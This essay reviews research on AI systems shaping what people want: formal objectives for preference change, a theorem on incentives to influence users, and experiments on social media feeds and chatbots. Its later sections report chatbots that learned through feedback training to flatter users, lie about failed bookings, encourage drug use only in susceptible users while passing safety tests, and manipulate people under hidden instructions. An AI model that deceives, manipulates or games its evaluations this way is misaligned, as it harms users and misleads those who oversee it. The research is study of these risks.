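Most readers will side with original Bob, but the numbers alone do not justify that choice. In a companion example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 while tired but at +100 once energised, even when she is judging nudges given while she is tired. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet many people would side with the later Diana. If those intuitions are right, any formula that uses only these numbers must get at least one of the cases wrong. Writing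 a single reward function that takes the person's cognitive state as an input does not help, because the designer must still decide which self's scores to use at each step.

### Eight objectives compared

Scoring everything by the preferences Bob had at the start protects him if he starts out as his original self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will act to keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Asking him for his preferences again every month may not help, because once converted, Bob will ask for more of the same.

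An AI assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant can motivate him. Once he is a poet, he will dislike it and score each step at −10. Each of those steps is still a success by his initial preferences, so the assistant keeps encouraging him. It would do the same if he scored them at −1,000, because its calculation leaves out his new preferences.

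Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | What the machine looks for | Motive | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest total, scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards creating selves who give high scores |
| Final reward | Highest total, scoring every step by her preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
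| Initial reward | Highest total, scoring every step by her preferences at the start | New preferences earn the machine nothing | Can lock preferences in, or make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Highest total, scoring each step by the preferences she would probably have had under the inaction baseline | Lets preferences develop without lock-in | Gives up on helping her improve on the baseline, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
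| Constrained real-time reward | Highest real-time total among policies that leave the baseline unchanged | Rules out influence altogether | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Highest score for the next step alone, by her present preferences | A machine that ignores the future won't invest in changing her | Can still influence her, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Highest total by one reward function that someone has declared correct | Some standpoint, such as a fully informed one, may be the right one | Someone must choose it, and serving it can still move her away from it |
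| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction, with no further gain possible for one self except at another's expense | No self loses by the machine's existence | One objecting self can block any action |

Real-time reward sounds the most natural, but besides the defect in the table, it can favor influencing a person even when both her original and altered selves would prefer inaction. Suppose the original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the altered self scores them 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing her until the last step earns 185. The altered self's scores are all 20 higher, which may only mean that she scores more generously. Pettigrew's weighted sums need a common scale for the same reason.

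Developers already use objectives similar to these, though mostly not because they were thinking about changing preferences. Recommenders that learn from clicks over a long period come close to using real-time reward. In chatbot training, people usually compare answers after reading them, which resembles final reward, so an answer can score well by flattering or persuading the person judging it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that preferences "constantly drift" and that a rater's may shift while she works through a long batch of examples. The usual model still reduces these preferences to a single scoring function.

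### Why changing the planning horizon is not a cure

Influencing Bob paid only from the third step, so one might simply stop the machine from planning that far. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues shows why long horizons are dangerous under real-time reward. It covers a finite world without chance, in which the person has two possible reward functions and one particular action switches her permanently from the original to the other. Influence becomes part of every best policy, for a long enough horizon, if

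average score per step after the switch − best average without the switch > ε

where ε can be any positive number, however small.

In the proof, the machine reaches the switch in a limited number of steps, so it can lose only a limited amount on the way. Afterwards it gains a little more than ε per step, on average, for as long as it runs. If the machine loses 1,000 points reaching the switch and then raises its average from 10 to 10.1 points per step, it makes up the loss after 10,000 steps. Such a world has only finitely many policies to consider, so some horizon is long enough for the influencing policy to outscore every policy that leaves the person alone.

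The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since he recovers when the system stops. It also doesn't show how often a machine could change real people into versions of themselves that score higher. And it applies to undiscounted sums, so a machine that heavily discounts the future might never make up for what it loses while changing the user. But even a tiny increase in score is enough, and a designer will find it hard to prove that no user could be changed in a way that produces one.

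A short horizon prevents manipulation that takes many steps and removes the incentive for manipulation whose reward comes late. But it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will show it, while a longer horizon discourages it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon may let the system discover ways of making people addicted.

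In some cases, influencing the user is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives a reward of -10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, falling by one each step after that. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system at 5 steps and at 20 would find nothing wrong.

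It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a system, though it looks short-sighted, converges on the best long-run policy if the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from the system's own recommendations and the predictions are accurate enough. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

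### When the safest rule is to do nothing

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to permit beneficial influence without deciding which self is right. It can do this when all the selves agree on something. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the machine may persuade Taylor to pursue either career. Cook-Taylor and teacher-Taylor each prefer their own career, so the rule leaves the choice between the two careers to an arbitrary tie-break. This allows an alarming amount of discretion, even though ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives.

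More often the selves disagree, and then the rule tends to permit only inaction, as it does for Bob, Derek and Diana. Inaction is right in Bob's case. But the rule gives a veto to every self that some policy could produce, even if no permitted policy would produce it. Suppose the system could also show Bob a good rebuttal of a hoax. Original Bob would be grateful, but converted Bob would object, so the rule would forbid the rebuttal even if converted Bob never came into existence.

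Doing nothing may not be an option either, because a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would do so by default, but it concedes that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Ashton and Franklin's complaint about the random feed applies here too.

The examples prove that each objective can fail, either by encouraging bad influence or by allowing too little influence. They involve only a few selves and invented scores, so they don't show how often the failures would occur with real users, and they don't rule out a better ninth objective. But better learning won't remove the difficulty, because the analysis already assumes that the machine knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another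 acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

The model also leaves out meta-preferences, as the paper acknowledges. Its reward functions score what happens in the world, but they can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. So the eight failures don't count against Russell's proposal, and testing it would require extending the model.

Kanwal and Tran build on this model. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and they replace its veto with their five limits. Their machine tries to improve well-being, which is close to the privileged reward in the table because someone must decide what true well-being is. Their test for regret resembles final reward, so Bob would pass it once converted. The limit on factual errors should prevent his conversion, because conspiracy theories are mostly false. If the machine had instead given him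 a passion for celebrity gossip, the main safeguard would be the limit on how far his preferences may change.

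## What is known about machines changing what people want

Russell thinks machines have already changed what people want on an enormous scale. His example in the first chapter of *Human Compatible* (pp. 8–9) is the algorithms that select content on social media, which companies typically design to maximise clicks. He argues that such an algorithm generates more revenue by making people's preferences more predictable than by showing them what they already like, since it can then show them items they will probably click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so making users more extreme increases revenue. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, though he allows that the algorithm may have had "a helping hand" from some humans.

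For this to be right, changing users' preferences must bring in more clicks, the algorithms in use must have learned to do it, and people's preferences must have changed as a result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The formal work on influence incentives and the 2022 simulation show that a system can benefit from changing its users. The evidence is mixed on whether it benefits from making them more politically extreme. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which sensational, moralising or hostile posts attracted more engagement. But *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that although political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, bitterly partisan ones drew no more than moderate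 ones. This suggests that a feed could gain engagement from politics without radicalising anyone. However, the study compared posts rather than users, and a committed partisan might still click more reliably than a moderate.

In a later interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, Russell is more guarded about what real algorithms do. He says that nobody outside the companies knows, because the companies keep the data to themselves. He says the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". With a company's records, one could look for items that a user is unlikely to click on but that the feed shows her because they make her more likely to click on other things later. Without those records, it is hard to distinguish a feed that has learned to change people from one that shows them what they already click on and changes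 them by accident.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Language models are easier to study because researchers can train their own. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to give more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, then used the updated version in the next round.

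Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot had learned harmful behaviour. Some simulated users wanted to take drugs or steal and gave high ratings to encouragement, so it learned to encourage them. When a flight booking failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage her from going to New York by bringing up the weather. With users who were considering something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

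Most real people don't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only a few were susceptible. Even when just 2 percent were, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and recommended drugs only to them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

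The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the test scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

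In much of this, the chatbot was indulging preferences rather than changing them, since the users who wanted drugs wanted them before it replied. The undecided smokers are closer to what Russell describes, because the chatbot learned to get them to do something that would raise its later ratings. But the researchers had designed those users to enjoy the harmful action, which they admit is unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only two exchanges. Theory predicts more manipulation when the chatbot is rewarded over more steps. The researchers tried as many as ten, but training became too unstable to test the prediction.

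A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

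This is good evidence that training on approval can have the predicted effect outside a simulation, although OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't say how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also doesn't report whether anyone's preferences changed.

Sycophancy extends beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study of 11 leading models, found that they affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophantic replies also made people trust the models more, which may lead them to seek more such replies. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' delusions after the users said they were frightened by what they were experiencing. Such reports can't show how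 common the problem is, but they concern changes of belief that the users themselves had begun to doubt.

### Experiments on feeds

Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known experiments on social media feeds during the 2020 US election. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with posts in reverse chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Companion experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast episode with one of the researchers, concluded that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

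Later experiments have found mostly small effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. Stray and colleagues, who work partly from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, tested five new rankings meant to reduce hostility or add reliable news.

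| Experiment | Participants | Length | Main effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users of X | 7 weeks in 2023 | Switching the algorithm on moved political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction | At the end of the 7 weeks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users of X | 1 week in 2024, after 3 days of observation | Feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees out of 100 with fewer hostile posts, and cooled by 2.5 with more | The day after |
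| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months in 2024–25 | Hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations | While the new rankings were still running |

All three studies measured attitudes rather than preferences in Russell's broad sense, though Gauthier and colleagues came fairly close by asking people to rank policy issues by priority. None of the results in the table shows how long a change lasts once the feed goes back to normal.

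Gauthier and colleagues have indirect evidence that the shift lasts. It occurred only among people who had been using the chronological feed and switched to the algorithm. For example, 25 percent of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following without it. If so, the 2020 experiments may have found no effect because they removed the algorithm after it had already changed people's opinions. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that the researchers couldn't measure, which could also explain why only their opinions shifted.

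A deployed algorithm can change people's political opinions, as Russell says, but X's algorithm did not change them in the way he describes. Opinions moved in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, and neither partisanship nor hostility between the parties changed. If the algorithm had made people predictable by making them extreme, one would expect users on both sides to move further toward their own extremes. The algorithm promoted conservative posts to users of both parties, perhaps because those posts attract engagement or because of what the platform's owner wants. Neither explanation requires the algorithm to have learned that conservative users click more.

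The results from Stray and colleagues give another reason to doubt that these algorithms are expert manipulators. Their rankings, delivered through a browser extension, reduced time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but increased time on X by 19. X may be optimising for something other than time. But if its algorithm had learned to change people to increase engagement, outsiders would be unlikely to improve on it in a measure as basic as time spent.

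Sceptics can also point out that the effects are small. In the same experiment, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades in the United States, so the experiment reversed about two and a half years of growth. But the gap was already growing in the 1980s, long before social media feeds existed, so algorithms can't have caused most of the rise. None of this evidence comes close to explaining the resurgence of fascism.

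In Russell's defence, these experiments changed only individual feeds. A platform that changed its algorithm for everyone would also change what politicians and journalists find worth posting. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The experiments could therefore have missed a large effect, but this is not evidence that one exists.

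### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike a feed, which can only choose what to show people, a chatbot can argue with them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side and, in some conversations, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after, and then had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

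On public policy, conversations with the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, though not detectably more willing to donate. On investments, the conversations also led more people to stake their own bonus. The model was about equally persuasive on policy whether or not it was told to manipulate people, although it used manipulative tactics in 30 percent of its replies when told to and 9 percent when not. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so findings from one country may not apply in another.

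The supplement experiment came closest to measuring preferences, because people said whether they would rather have a stronger product or one with fewer side effects. The model reversed people's choices more often than the cards did only when it had instructions to manipulate, and it had no detectable effect on whether they would pay for a trial. Even a reversed choice may be a preference update, since someone who hears that a sleeping aid causes grogginess may switch to the other product without minding grogginess any more than before.

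*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied more everyday requests for advice. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States talked to GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the person dependent on it, or benign, such as encouraging the person's independence. Participants rated their agreement with a related belief before and after. The researchers then scored the conversations with existing tools for detecting manipulation, and the scores had little relation to how much people's beliefs had changed. This fits the policy results from Google DeepMind. A regulator who bans recognisable tactics may therefore leave much of the influence in place.

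Both studies measured the effects immediately after the conversation. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work by Costello and colleagues in which AI advice changed beliefs and the changes persisted after the adviser was gone, so some effects probably last.

Whether this should worry Russell depends on how the persuasion works. According to Akbulut and colleagues, large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of facts, and that personalising the message or using a bigger model matters less. Shen and colleagues mention a study of 4,088 Americans in which chatbots moved opinions in the same direction as organised public deliberation does. Learning facts is mostly preference update, and Russell does not object to people changing their minds after deliberation. But a chatbot with a hidden aim can choose which facts to supply. Robbie can steer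 Harriet towards a gravel garden by telling her only true things about gravel and never mentioning roses.

### Clicks, approval and what people want

A system that learns from clicks may serve people badly even if it never changes them, because they click on things they would rather not see. Stray and colleagues cite a study by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which political tweets that Twitter's algorithm recommended left users feeling angry or sad. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues supports this, since people whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, with no detectable fall in engagement. The difference in mood was gone by the day after the experiment. Also, people who are angered by a post about a scandal may still be glad they read it.

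A machine that used ratings instead of clicks would not necessarily get closer to what people want on reflection. Under the new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was clearest among people who received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, although the extra news was also one of the two changes that significantly reduced hostility. ChatGPT's users also approved of the version that flattered them.

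It is also hard to find out whether people accept having been changed. In his interview, Russell says that users whom social media has turned into neo-fascists don't resent it, because they think they were deluded before. Asking for consent in advance, as Ashton and Franklin propose, avoids that difficulty, but somebody has to predict the change and describe it to the user. Users may not notice the change themselves. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants reported no impact on their experience of X. Machines can't yet predict such changes reliably either. When Shen and colleagues asked leading language models to forecast how far each person's belief would move, the forecasts correlated only moderately with the actual changes (0.3 to 0.5) and were systematically too low, so a warning based on them would have understated the risk.
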